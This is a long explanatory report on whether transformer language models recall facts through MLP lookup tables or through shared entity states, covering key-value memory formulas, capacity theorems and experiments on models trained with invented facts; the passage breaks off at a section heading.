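# How language models recall facts: lookup table or shared entity state

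## The two accounts and where their predictions differ

Factual recall means completing a sentence with a fact that the sentence does not contain. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It learns facts as a by-product of training, in which an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the predictions fit a very large body of text. A trained model such as GPT-2 or Llama can then complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a sentence about what the French speak with "French", and one about where France lies with "Europe".

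Researchers disagree about how these three facts relate to each other inside the model. On the lookup account, certain layers work as a table in which a pattern in the text retrieves a stored association, and the three facts are separate entries. On the entity-state account, the model forms one internal state for France, and many components read different attributes from it. The difference matters when someone edits the model. If the facts are separate entries, correcting one should leave the others unchanged, including any that the correction makes false. Someone who changes a shared state might hope that those facts would update too.

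### How a model completes "The capital of France is"

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; this sentence makes five. It gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (24 in GPT-2 Medium, 48 in the largest GPT-2). A layer does not overwrite a vector. It adds to it:

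new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. Attention heads add information copied from one position to another, but only from earlier tokens to later ones. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, or "feed-forward") layer computes what it adds at each position using only the vector at that position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position, here the one at "is", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Paris" gets the highest probability.

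"France" is at the fourth position and the model makes its prediction at the fifth, so attention heads have to move information from one to the other. Much of the disagreement is about what information they move. They may move little more than the country's identity, in which case a later layer has to supply "Paris". Or the vector at "France" may already contain "Paris", along with much else about the country, before a head copies from it.

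Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris), (France, language, French) or (France, continent, Europe). The input sentence provides the subject and the relation, and the model must produce the object.

### The MLP layer as a key-value memory

An MLP layer consists of neurons, several thousand of them in most models. Each neuron i has two vectors, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and the layer computes

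MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

where x is the vector that comes in from the residual stream. The dot product kᵢ · x measures how closely x matches the key. The function f turns the match into a coefficient, in the simplest case by setting negative numbers to zero and leaving positive ones alone (a function known as ReLU). The layer multiplies each value by its coefficient, adds up the results and writes the sum back into the stream. The formula leaves out constant bias terms, which can set a minimum match below which a neuron contributes nothing.

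In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) compared an MLP layer to a key-value memory, which checks an input against its keys and returns a mixture of the values whose keys match. The two have the same formula, except that the memory scales the coefficients on the values to add up to one and the MLP layer does not. Without this scaling, many neurons can respond strongly at once. In the 16-layer model they studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. A fact therefore need not have its own neuron, and "lookup table" describes the layer only loosely.

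The formula is also weak evidence for the lookup account, because any two-layer network of this kind fits it, whatever the network computes. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) traces how GPT-2 Medium completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. MLP layers do most of that numerical comparison, and they have keys and values like all the others. The lookup account goes beyond the formula by claiming that the keys match recognisable patterns and the values hold what belongs with them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a very simple version, in which one neuron stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, another stands for "in San Francisco", and a single large weight between them encodes the fact.

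In that example, the key is the entity alone, but other versions use the entity together with the relation. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), for instance, constructs an MLP memory that takes the sum of a subject vector and a relation vector as input and outputs the answer. To see how such a key works, suppose that France, Japan, capital and language each have a vector of length one, at right angles to the others. Suppose also that a neuron has the key France + capital, and that its function f subtracts 1 from the match and sets negative results to zero. The input France + capital gives a match of 2 and a coefficient of 1. France + language and Japan + capital each give a match of 1 and a coefficient of 0. The neuron therefore responds only when France and capital appear together, so its value can simply be a vector that raises the probability of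 "Paris".

French and Europe then need their own neurons, with the keys France + language and France + continent. The only connection between the three facts is that their keys all include France.

### The entity-state account

Now let the key be France alone and drop the subtraction. The neuron responds with a coefficient of 1 whichever relation the sentence is about, so its value has to serve all of them. It can do so by writing several attributes into the residual stream at once:

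state(France) = [capital: Paris] + [language: French] + [continent: Europe]

Each bracket stands for a vector in its own part of the space, so a later component can pick out one part and ignore the rest. This report calls any component or computation that extracts an attribute in this way a "reader", and calls the use of one internal variable by many readers "fan-out".

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gave the account its usual form. Early and middle layers add attributes to the vector at the last token of the entity's name, a process called enrichment. Information about the relation moves separately to the last position of the sentence, where it determines which attribute the model extracts from the enriched vector, mostly through attention heads.

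An experiment on this sentence supports the view that the relation arrives separately. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) replaced the vector at the last token of one sentence with the vector at the last token of another, layer by layer, in four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the receiving sentence asked for the capital of France and the donor asked for the language of Japan, insertion in the middle layers mostly produced "French", which combines the donor's relation with the receiving sentence's country. The donor's country took over only when the vector was inserted in later layers. The relation began to transfer 10 to 16 layers before the country did, a gap of 31–44% of the network's depth.

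This order is expected if the relation reaches the last position first and the attribute follows. But the order would be much the same if the country's name followed instead and a late MLP layer then looked up the relation and country together. The timing shows that the relation and the entity reach the last position separately, but not what form the entity has when it arrives.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) draw the sharpest contrast between the two kinds of storage in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. In one of their constructions, a wide MLP layer matches the exact pair of subject and relation. In another, each subject's vector already contains all its answers, stacked in blocks, and a small MLP layer lets through the block that the relation selects. The small layer holds no facts about any particular subject. These are idealised models in which each subject is a single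 token with a learned vector. The researchers suggest that a similar structure might arise at intermediate layers in real models, especially for names of several tokens.

### France, step by step

If the model uses a lookup keyed by entity and relation, it first marks "France" as a country and "capital" as the relation. Attention heads bring both to the last position, where an MLP layer matches the pair and writes "Paris". The same steps produce the language and the continent, but a different set of neurons matches each pair, writing "French" for the language and "Europe" for the continent. The model never needs a vector that contains all three answers.

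Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) explain the capital sentence in roughly this way in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, on 225 prompts (15 countries in 15 wordings) and found two attention heads, in layers 9 and 10 by their numbering, that move the country's name to the last position. A deep MLP layer then pushes the vector there towards the capital, as if applying the function get_capital(X) to "France".

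Under the entity-state account, recall starts earlier, at the position of "France". MLP layers there add Paris, French, Europe and many other attributes to the vector before attention moves any of them to later positions. Information about the relation reaches the position of "is". If the relation is "capital", attention heads at "is" attend to "France" and extract Paris. For "language" or "continent", the vector at "France" can be the same, and only the extraction at "is" differs.

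The circuit traced in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* fits this description. In GPT-2 Medium, MLP layers 0, 1, 6 and 9 to 14 build up the vector at the country's position, and seven heads in layers 14 to 21 attend to it from "is" and promote the capital. The data covered 47 countries whose names and capitals are single tokens. The tracing covered only capitals, so it didn't test fan-out, in which the same vector is also used to answer the questions about language and continent. Testing that requires an experiment with several relations.

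The two studies differ in model size and method, so both may be right about the cases they examined. Their accounts are also more similar than they seem. Lv and colleagues identified heads that move the name, but one of these heads also maps countries to capitals by itself, so part of the "function" happens during the move. Even when "France" is the most prominent token in a head's output, the output can still contain other attributes less prominently.

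### Where the accounts overlap

The model starts with the same embedding vector for the word "France" in every sentence, and the layers above build the entity state by adding what the weights contain about the country. If an MLP layer does this by matching the name and writing a bundle of attributes, the entity state is itself the output of a lookup. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that the two mechanisms "need not compete", because lookup-like computation can build the enriched vector from which a relation then selects an attribute.

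Work often cited for the lookup account already contained elements of both accounts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a subject and output memorised properties of it. When they inserted a new fact into a model, they derived the key from the subject alone and encoded both the relation and the object in the value. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for "entity cells", single neurons that respond to one entity across differently worded prompts and output a representation of it. Such a neuron is a key-value pair that also gives access to an entity state.

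So "lookup or entity state" is too coarse a choice, and it helps to separate three claims that differ in strength.

The weak claim is that MLP layers retrieve something, meaning they add information about France that the sentence does not contain. Few researchers would deny this altogether, though how much MLP layers contribute varies by model. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models and found that in the Qwen-based ones, the attention modules of the earliest layers contribute more to factual recall than the MLP layers do.

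The middle claim is that the model retrieves a bundle of attributes keyed by the entity. The mechanism that Meng and colleagues proposed is an instance of this, while the pair-keyed lookup contradicts it. Such a bundle can exist even if no component cleanly reads out a single attribute. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) finds that subject heads, which respond to the subject, also extract attributes unrelated to the question. Relation heads, which respond to the relation, promote many possible answers of the right kind. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers also boost many of the candidates. The correct answer wins because these contributions add up. If that holds for France, subject heads may promote "French" even when the question is about the capital, and the other contributions must tip the sum towards "Paris".

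The strong claim is that the bundle is one coherent state that the model can update, so that changing one attribute also changes whatever follows from it. Storing the attributes in the same vector does not guarantee this. The three brackets in the formula for France could be independent, so that replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" would leave everything else unchanged, including whatever follows from the location of the capital. A probe (a simple function trained to predict a property from internal vectors) could still find all three attributes in such a vector. That result would support the middle claim but would not be evidence for or against the strong one.

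### Four tests

The table gives what one should expect on each view if it were the whole story.

| Test | Lookup keyed by entity and relation | Bundle keyed by the entity | One coherent, updatable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the key the entity alone, or the entity with the relation? | Retrieval needs both | The entity is enough | The entity is enough |
| Does replacing the entity vector change all the answers together? | Yes, if the lookup comes after the replacement | Yes | Yes |
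| Does changing one fact change the facts it implies? | Only if the model works them out afresh | Only if the model works them out afresh | Yes |
| Do names, aliases, descriptions and inferences lead to the same state? | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes |

Word order can help show whether the lookup key is the name alone or the name paired with the relation. In a sentence that begins "France has its capital in", the name comes before the relation. Attention heads copy information only forwards, so nothing about capitals can reach the position of "France", and any attributes that appear there must come from a lookup that didn't use the relation. In "The capital of France is", a head can bring "capital" to "France" before the MLP layers act, so a lookup keyed on the pair could take place at the name itself. Because earlier words affect the vector at the name, Meng and colleagues computed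 their keys as an average over 50 random beginnings.

Replacing the entity vector may not distinguish the two accounts. If an experimenter replaces the vector at "France" with the one at "Japan" and the answers become Tokyo, Japanese and Asia, the vector might contain all three attributes, or it might contain only Japan's identity, which later pair-keyed lookups use to retrieve each answer. The layer matters, because in the very first one the exchange amounts to typing a different word. Agarwal found that exchanging the vector at the entity's own token carried the donor's answer over in 90–100% of cases in early and middle layers, but any account would predict the early-layer result.

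A sharper version of the test records the entity's vector in a question about one relation and uses it in a question about another. If the model had already looked up the entity-relation pair at the name, the recorded vector would hold the wrong attribute for the new question. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, ran such a test using changes in the vectors rather than whole vectors. They replaced one entity with another in two source questions, recorded the change halfway through the network, and added it to a question about a different relation of the same entity. They then compared the resulting shift in the probabilities of two answers with the shift produced by actually replacing the entity. In small Qwen and Llama models, the transfer reduced the error by 45% and 49% relative to predicting no shift. Most of what transferred was a shift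 common to both questions; the part specific to each relation did not transfer reliably. This suggests that some information about the entity can be reused across questions, but much of the response still depends on the question.

For the test of implied facts, suppose someone edits a model to change (France, capital, Paris) to (France, capital, Lyon). The river that runs through the French capital should change from the Seine to the Rhône, while the language and the continent should stay the same. Researchers call the changes that ought to follow ripple effects. Passing this test would not prove that the model has a coherent state, because a model with only separate entries could look up Lyon and then Lyon's river. If the model fails, it may lack a shared state, or the edit may have been too crude to reach it, for instance by making the word "Lyon" more likely after certain phrases. The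 test is therefore most informative when the model has been shown to chain the two facts but still gives the old answer after the change.

The last test is whether different names and descriptions of an entity lead to the same state. Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B that the same neuron responded most stably to "Barack Obama" and to most misspellings and variants of the name, which takes much more than matching one string of letters. They saw similar robustness for acronyms such as FBI and for Paris in several languages. Descriptions are harder for models to use than names. *Memory Injections* (2023) describes a model that correctly completes a sentence about the location of the Great Barrier Reef, and identifies "the largest coral reef" as the Great Barrier Reef when prompted, but fails when that description replaces the name in the sentence about location. Even a full name can lead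 to the wrong associations. Rohweder and colleagues report that for the actor Rolf Thommessen, their readout of the model's associations put "whistlebl" first, apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing.

The hardest case is when the model has to infer the entity. A passage might mention the Louvre, the Marseillaise and a president in the Élysée Palace without ever naming France. If later parts of the model used the vectors at the end of that passage in the same way as the vector at "France", and replacing them changed the same answers, a lookup table keyed on the country's name could not explain the result.

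## Mathematical results on how facts can be stored

Researchers have designed networks by hand for both accounts and proved how large each network has to be. These designs let readers check by arithmetic what "lookup" and "entity state" mean. The simplest design is a memory made of a single matrix.

### One matrix as a memory

An associative memory holds pairs of vectors, each a key and a value, in one weight matrix. Teuvo Kohonen described this form in 1972. To store a key k with a value v, one adds the outer product vkᵀ, the matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of v times the b-th number of k. For n pairs this gives

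W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

To recall a value, one multiplies W by its key:

W kⱼ = (kⱼ · kⱼ) vⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (kᵢ · kⱼ) vᵢ

If the key has length one, the first term equals the stored value. The sum after it is interference from the other pairs. When all the keys are at right angles to each other, the interference is zero and recall is exact, but a space of d dimensions can hold at most d such keys.

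Suppose the keys have two dimensions, with France = (1, 0), Japan = (0, 1) and Italy = (0.8, 0.6). Italy's key overlaps with both of the others. Let the values be Paris = (1, 0, 0), Tokyo = (0, 1, 0) and Rome = (0, 0, 1). The three outer products add up to a matrix with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying it by each key gives these scores:

| Key | Paris | Tokyo | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
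| France | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Japan | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Italy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |

Every row has some interference, but the correct capital still scores highest in each. That is enough for a language model that picks the top-scoring token, so this memory stores three pairs with two-dimensional keys.

Interference does more damage when several keys share a value. If we add Spain = (−0.8, 0.6) and store currencies instead of capitals, Japan's key gives the yen a score of 1 and the euro a score of 0 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the answer is wrong. No other matrix would solve the problem, because the keys for Italy and Spain add up to 1.2 times the key for Japan. Any matrix that scores the euro above the yen for both Italy and Spain therefore does the same for Japan.

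### How many pairs fit

In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) gave every token a fixed random vector, because a memory is one part of a larger network that uses the same vectors for other purposes, so training cannot tailor them to this one task. They proved that a matrix with d² entries can store about d² key-value pairs, up to logarithmic factors, if no two keys share a value. Storage therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters. If the keys had to be at right angles to each other, the matrix could store at most d pairs.

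The figure follows from a rough calculation. Two random vectors of length one typically have a dot product of about 1/√d. Each stored pair changes a wrong answer's score by the product of two such dot products, one between keys and one between values, which is about 1/d. These changes have random signs, so n of them add up to about √n/d, while the right answer scores about 1. The largest of n wrong scores is about √(2 log n) times the typical one, so it matches the right answer's score when d² = 2n log n.

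Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that, as d grows, this is the exact limit on how many pairs a single matrix can store and still recall all of them. For d = 1,000 the formula gives about 46,000 pairs, although matrices of ordinary size can hold somewhat more than it predicts.

The plain sum of outer products is not the best matrix. Barnfield's team proved that it works once d² exceeds 8n log n, which is four times the minimum. In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) reached the same limit by another route and worked out how the best matrix differs. In the plain sum, the scores of right answers fluctuate widely, and some fall below their strongest competitor. The best matrix raises each right answer's score to just above its strongest competitor. This requires fitting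 all the pairs together, so even in this simplest kind of lookup, the most efficient storage does not keep the entries separate.

The logarithm in the formula comes from requiring the right answer to always rank first. Barnfield and colleagues also studied a weaker requirement, that the right answer rank within some fixed top fraction of the candidates. A matrix can then store a number of pairs proportional to d², with no logarithm. The weaker requirement may be enough for a component whose output later layers refine.

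### Facts with a subject and a relation

The key for a fact triple has two parts, the subject and the relation. Nichani and colleagues therefore placed a subject token and a relation token among irrelevant tokens. They asked how large a one-layer transformer must be to produce the answer every time, and gave two designs that do so.

In one construction, attention picks out "France" and "capital" and adds their vectors, and an MLP layer maps each such sum to its answer. This is the lookup keyed by entity and relation. The number of MLP parameters must grow in proportion to the number of facts, again up to logarithmic factors.

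The other design has no MLP layer. The attention heads map "France" to the sum of the vectors for all its answers, Paris + French + Europe, and "capital" to the sum of the vectors for all capitals. Paris is the only answer in both sums, so it gets the highest score. The vectors need at least as many dimensions as the number of relations or the number of possible answers to one relation, whichever is larger. The design therefore needs few dimensions only when the relations have few possible answers.

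So a model can use attention parameters in place of MLP parameters. In these designs, doing so also replaces a lookup keyed by the subject-relation pair with a bundle of answers keyed by the entity. The attention design closely resembles the subject heads and relation heads that *Summing Up the Facts* found in real models. It depends on the assumption that each answer belongs to only one relation. If a woman was born in Paris and works in Rome, her name promotes both cities and "born in" promotes all cities, so Paris and Rome tie.

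Nichani's team also trained models of many shapes on random facts. The largest set of facts a model could learn with 99% accuracy grew linearly with the model's total parameter count. With 32 subjects and 32 relations, models with fewer MLP parameters did as well if they had more attention parameters. These tests measured only accuracy, so they do not show whether the trained models used either design.

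The researchers also proved that, when there are far more subjects than relations, a simplified model goes through a stage of training in which its prediction depends only on the relation, before it learns to use the subject. At this stage, if prompted for the capital of France, the model would output the capital of a random country.

This efficiency depends on using random vectors. The MLP memory in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* instead uses orthogonal vectors and has three neurons for every possible combination of subject and answer, or 120,000 neurons for 200 countries and 200 capitals. This design lets the memory recover any element of a triple from the other two.

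### MLP layers built to hold facts

There are F^F possible sets of F facts if each fact has F possible answers, so a memory that can store any one of them needs at least F log₂F bits. For a million facts, that is about 20 bits per fact. A layer with one neuron per fact is far above this minimum, because every neuron has a key and a value with d numbers each. The MLP design of Nichani's team grows much more slowly with F, but the proven bound on its size still exceeds the minimum by a factor of about (log F)¹¹.

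Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, closed the gap for well-spread output vectors. Their MLP turns each key into a code of length proportional to log F, then expands the code into a full output vector. For each number in the code, the construction solves a system of linear equations with one equation per fact, which requires about two weights per fact. The expansion can use a random matrix, because a random projection to a few multiples of log F dimensions usually preserves enough to tell F vectors apart. In total, the MLP needs a number of parameters proportional to F log F, and more if the output vectors are close together.

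*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached the same growth rate with a construction closer to the original sum of outer products, which is also called a Hebbian memory. Before storing a key, the layer applies two random linear functions to it and multiplies the results together. The overlap between two transformed keys is then approximately the square of their original overlap, so overlaps near 1 barely change but small ones shrink. In the currency example, Japan's overlaps of 0.6 with Italy and Spain become 0.36 each. The euro's score falls to 0.72 while the yen's stays at 1, so the layer can correctly recall every currency in the example, which no single matrix could do.

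In both constructions, each fact is spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps store many facts. The "separate entries" of the lookup account are therefore separate only in the layer's outputs. Adjusting a few weights to correct one fact may disturb unrelated ones.

Garcia and colleagues also proved that, under a mild condition, any MLP layer can be rewritten exactly as a memory of this kind, with the layer's own outputs as the stored values. Because this result, like the key-value formula, applies to every layer, it is not evidence that any particular layer works as a lookup table.

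A transformer also has to use the memory. Attention delivers a noisy version of the key, so the right answer must score higher than the others by a clear margin. When Garcia's team placed trained MLPs in a transformer, the MLPs stored every fact as soon as the smallest margin was positive, but the transformer answered reliably only once that margin was well above zero.

### Storing the attributes in the entity's vector

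All these memories keep the token vectors fixed and store the facts in the weights. In their first theorem, Ravfogel and colleagues instead keep the weights fixed and store the facts in the token vectors, which gives an exact version of the entity-state account. The construction is small enough to build by hand for three invented people, two relations and three cities.

Suppose each city has a two-number code, with Paris = (1, 1), Rome = (1, −1) and Tokyo = (−1, 1). A person's vector is the birthplace's code followed by the workplace's code and a final zero.

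| Person | Born in | Works in | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Paris | Rome | (1, 1, 1, −1, 0) |
| Ben | Rome | Tokyo | (1, −1, −1, 1, 0) |
| Chloe | Tokyo | Paris | (−1, 1, 1, 1, 0) |

The relations use only the last position. "Born in" is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and "works in" is (0, 0, 0, 0, 2). For the input "Ana works in", attention adds the vectors for "Ana" and "works in" and gets (1, 1, 1, −1, 2).

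A small MLP now selects a block. It gives each block a penalty p, equal to twice the difference between the block's number and the last entry of the vector. The first block gets 2 × |2 − 1| = 2 and the second gets 0. Each number x in a block then becomes

max(0, x − p) − max(0, −x − p)

This leaves x unchanged when p = 0, and gives zero when p = 2 because x is either 1 or −1. The first block becomes (0, 0), the second stays (1, −1), and their sum is the code for Rome. The sum's dot product is 2 with Rome's code, 0 with Paris's and −2 with Tokyo's. With "born in", the penalties swap and the output is Paris. Unlike the attention design of Nichani's team, this one also works for cities that answer both questions.

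In the general theorem, N subjects have R relations each, and each attribute has a code of 6 log₂N entries, each 1 or −1. Codes of that length suffice because N random ones have a good chance of including no two that are too similar. A subject's vector has 6R log₂N + 1 dimensions, and the width of the MLP grows as R log N. For a million subjects with ten relations, the vector has about 1,200 dimensions. A second version of the proof replaces the MLP with R attention heads, each of which reads out an attribute simply by copying one block of the subject's vector.

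If Ana moves to a job in Tokyo, two numbers in her vector change and the MLP stays the same. But if the vectors had a third block for the country where each person works, Ana's would still contain the code for Italy after the move. The theorem therefore describes a bundle of facts keyed by the entity, not a coherent state.

### Questions that chain several facts

Answering "Who is the mother of Ana's wife?" requires two facts in sequence. Ravfogel and colleagues compared three designs for a chain of k facts. The table uses N for the number of subjects and R for the number of relations, and omits constant factors.

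| Design | Layers | Embedding dimension | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one fact per layer | k | k + log N + log R | N × R |
| Store every chain in the subject's vector | k | Rᵏ log N + k | Rᵏ log N |
| Write out each intermediate answer | 1 | R log N + k | R log N |

For a million people, ten relations and chains of three facts, the lookup design needs vectors of only about 30 dimensions, but each MLP layer needs about ten million neurons, one for every pair of person and relation. The layers of a standard transformer do not share weights, so the facts are stored three times. The second design lets the model read the answer from the first person's vector, but that vector must cover 1,000 possible chains, which takes about 20,000 dimensions. A fourth step would multiply the number of dimensions by ten.

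If the model writes "Ana's wife is Chloe" before it continues, about 230 dimensions are enough, because Chloe's name is then part of the input and the embedding table supplies her vector with all of her facts. A model that works out "Chloe" only internally doesn't get this vector from the table, so it needs another way to retrieve her attributes, such as a later MLP layer.

Another theorem covers models that answer in one pass, without writing out intermediate steps. If a person's vector is too small to hold that person's own facts, the attention and MLP weights must store the rest. If the vector is large enough to hold every chain, the lower bound on the weights disappears. For vector sizes in between, the proof gives a weaker bound, and the researchers expect the true requirement to be higher.

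These theorems concern random relations, which have no patterns that would let a model store less. Real facts are more regular. For example, most people's native language is easy to guess from their birthplace, and a model can use such patterns instead of storing both facts for each person.

### Whether moving the facts makes a different memory

The entity-state design stores facts in its embedding table instead of its MLP. Its MLP therefore grows with log N, whereas a lookup's grows with N, but the table has N rows of about 6R log₂N numbers each. The total size is proportional to NR log N, as in the best lookup designs, and no memory for arbitrary facts could grow more slowly. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total is similar.

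The table is arguably itself a lookup, since the token "Ana" selects a row that contains the answers. Another construction in the paper stores each fact in the vector of its answer. If every answer belongs to exactly one subject and relation, the vector for "Paris" can be the code for France joined to the code for "capital". Attention adds the vectors of the two input tokens, and the result is the vector for Paris. The MLP stores nothing, and France's vector contains no attributes. Where the facts are stored in a theorem's construction therefore depends partly on which vectors the designer can choose.

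The organisation still matters when the total is the same. In the entity-state design, one step retrieves both Ana's birthplace and her workplace, and the same selector works for every person, including people added later. Computation also differs, since for each token a transformer reads only one row of the embedding table but uses all the weights in an ordinary MLP layer.

Most entities also have names of several tokens, so they have no single row of their own in the table. An early MLP layer would have to produce the vector with all the blocks when it receives the name. The first stage of Dugan and colleagues' construction could do this, since it can map N names to any chosen vectors of m numbers with about 2mN weights. With m = 6R log₂N, the number of weights again grows as NR log N. A lookup by name followed by a small selector needs about as many weights as a lookup by name and relation,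 so parameter counts alone give no reason to expect one rather than the other in a real model.

The proofs also don't establish which design training produces, since they show only that suitable weights exist or that no weights can beat a certain bound. Training can easily reach some of the designs. For example, a single step of gradient descent, the standard training method, on a simple objective gives the plain sum of outer products. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) analyses how a one-layer transformer with overlapping token vectors learns facts from a limited number of examples. Ravfogel's team found structure like that of their theorem in small models trained with learnable embeddings, but not when they froze the embeddings at random values.

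Trained MLPs also store more facts per parameter than designed ones. They needed about 20 times fewer parameters than the construction by Dugan's team, and 6 to 10 times fewer than the best construction by Garcia's team. Training may therefore find ways of storing facts that nobody has yet described.

A transformer may not use the facts stored in its MLP. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues had to change their transformer's architecture so that it would read facts from the MLP rather than memorise them elsewhere. They removed the residual connections, which would have let information bypass the MLP, and fixed the attention matrices that could otherwise have stored the facts. An ordinary language model has no such restrictions, so its facts could be in the embeddings, the attention heads, the MLP layers or all three.

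## Models trained from scratch on invented facts

Researchers study how training stores facts by training models on invented ones. They then know which facts the training data contains, how often each appears and in what words, and they can keep some questions out of the data. Web text may give the capital of France in thousands of wordings, including the exact question the experimenter asks, and a model trained on it can also guess some answers from related facts. If the invented facts are random, none of them follows from the others, so the model has to store each one. Most of these models are also small enough to train many times, with one part changed each time.

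### Trainable and frozen entity vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether trained models develop something like the design in their theorem, where each subject's vector contains all of its answers. They trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and between 2 and 16 relations. Each relation randomly assigned a different attribute to every subject, and all relations used the same 4,096 attributes. With 16 relations, a model had to learn 65,536 facts.

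Every model came in two versions, one with trainable subject vectors and one with those vectors frozen at their random starting values. The frozen version had to store the facts in its other weights. With trainable vectors, 128 dimensions were enough to learn all the facts, whatever the number of relations, but the frozen version needed 512 dimensions when there were 16 relations.

Some gap is unsurprising, because freezing the subject vectors takes away storage. At 128 dimensions, the table of subject vectors contains about 524,000 numbers, four times as many as the MLP. The growth in the required dimension is more informative. For eight relations, the researchers searched for the smallest dimension d that gave 95% accuracy as the number of subjects rose from 128 to 32,768. With trainable vectors, each doubling of the number of subjects added a roughly constant number of dimensions. With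 frozen vectors, each doubling multiplied the dimension by about 2 if the MLP kept a width of 64 neurons, and by about 1.4 if its width grew with d. One would expect these frozen-vector rates if the MLP stores the facts, because its number of weights is proportional to d when its width is fixed and to d² when its width grows with d.

For each relation, the researchers then used some of the subjects to fit a linear map from a subject's trained vector to the vector of its attribute, and tested the map on the remaining subjects. Because the facts are random, the map can work on new subjects only if all subjects' vectors encode the relation in the same way. In models with enough dimensions, the maps were nearly perfect for every relation. On frozen vectors, they performed at chance because training had stored no facts in them.

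A model might contain this information without using it, so the researchers also changed the vectors. They computed the smallest change that would make the map for one relation point to a different attribute, much as one might replace Paris with Lyon in the vector for France. They then measured A, the share of cases in which the model's answer changed accordingly, and C, the share in which its answers for the other relations stayed the same. They combined the two as

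selectivity = √(A × C)

so that a change which disrupts everything scores as badly as one which has no effect. Selectivity was high in all models with enough dimensions. The score is somewhat generous, because the researchers tried restricting the change to different numbers of directions and reported the best result for each model. Even so, it shows that the model uses the attributes in the vector and that one of them can change without the others. This supports a bundle of attributes keyed by the entity. It cannot show whether the bundle is a coherent state, because random facts have no consequences that ought to change with them.

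The last test replaced all the facts at once. The researchers froze the trained model and drew new random attributes for every subject. For each subject, they calculated the shortest vector that the fitted maps would decode into the new attributes, and replaced the old vector with it. The model answered questions about the new facts with what they call "substantial accuracy", while the models trained with frozen vectors stayed near chance. An MLP that had memorised which subject goes with which attribute could not have answered correctly, so this one had learned a general procedure for selecting the attribute that matches the relation, for any subject.

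The same team trained models on chains of up to four facts, with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions. Models with trainable vectors were nearly perfect when they wrote out each intermediate answer, even with 16 relations. Models that had to answer directly got much worse as the chains grew longer or the number of relations increased, as expected from the theorems on vector size.

### Errors when the vectors are too small

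A model's mistakes can also help distinguish the two kinds of storage. If a subject's vector has too few dimensions to give each relation its own part, the parts overlap, and the MLP passes on a mixture. The model's wrong answers should then tend to be other attributes of the same subject, such as "French" for the capital of France. Ravfogel and colleagues trained models with too few dimensions for 16 relations and classified every error. The table pairs models of similar accuracy.

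| Subject vectors | Dimensions | Accuracy | Errors that give the same subject's attribute for another relation | Median rank of the right answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable | 24 | 6% | 78% | 36 |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 124 |
| Trainable | 48 | 59% | 84% | 3 |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 7 |

In the model with 48 trainable dimensions, the right attribute received 36% of the probability on average, and the subject's 15 other attributes together received 34%. A random wrong answer would be one of those 15 only 0.37% of the time, so the model had clearly identified the right subject but was failing to separate its attributes.

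A lookup keyed by subject and relation should also make some errors of this kind, because keys such as France + capital and France + language overlap. This overlap may be why the share in the frozen models is far above 0.37%. The two kinds of storage therefore differ in how large the share is, and the comparison is only valid between models that are about equally accurate.

These errors only loosely resemble the hallucinations the researchers compare them to, in which a language model confuses one capital with another. That mistake gives the right relation for the wrong country, but in their models with 24 to 48 trainable dimensions, the attribute of a similar subject made up only about 3% of errors. A real language model can also rule out "French" as a capital because it is not a city, even if the vector for France produces it. The models in the experiment could not rule out answers this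 way, because any of the 4,096 attributes could answer any question.

Other features of the set-up also favour the entity-state design. Each subject is a single token, so training can put its facts directly in that token's vector. The model has only one layer, and it gives equal attention to every token. In a model with dozens of layers, training could store facts in many MLPs between the name and the answer. The experiments show that training can produce a shared bundle with a general reader when the architecture makes one easy to build. Experiments on larger models and more natural text are needed to find out how often this happens elsewhere.

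### Vectors that encode how entities are related

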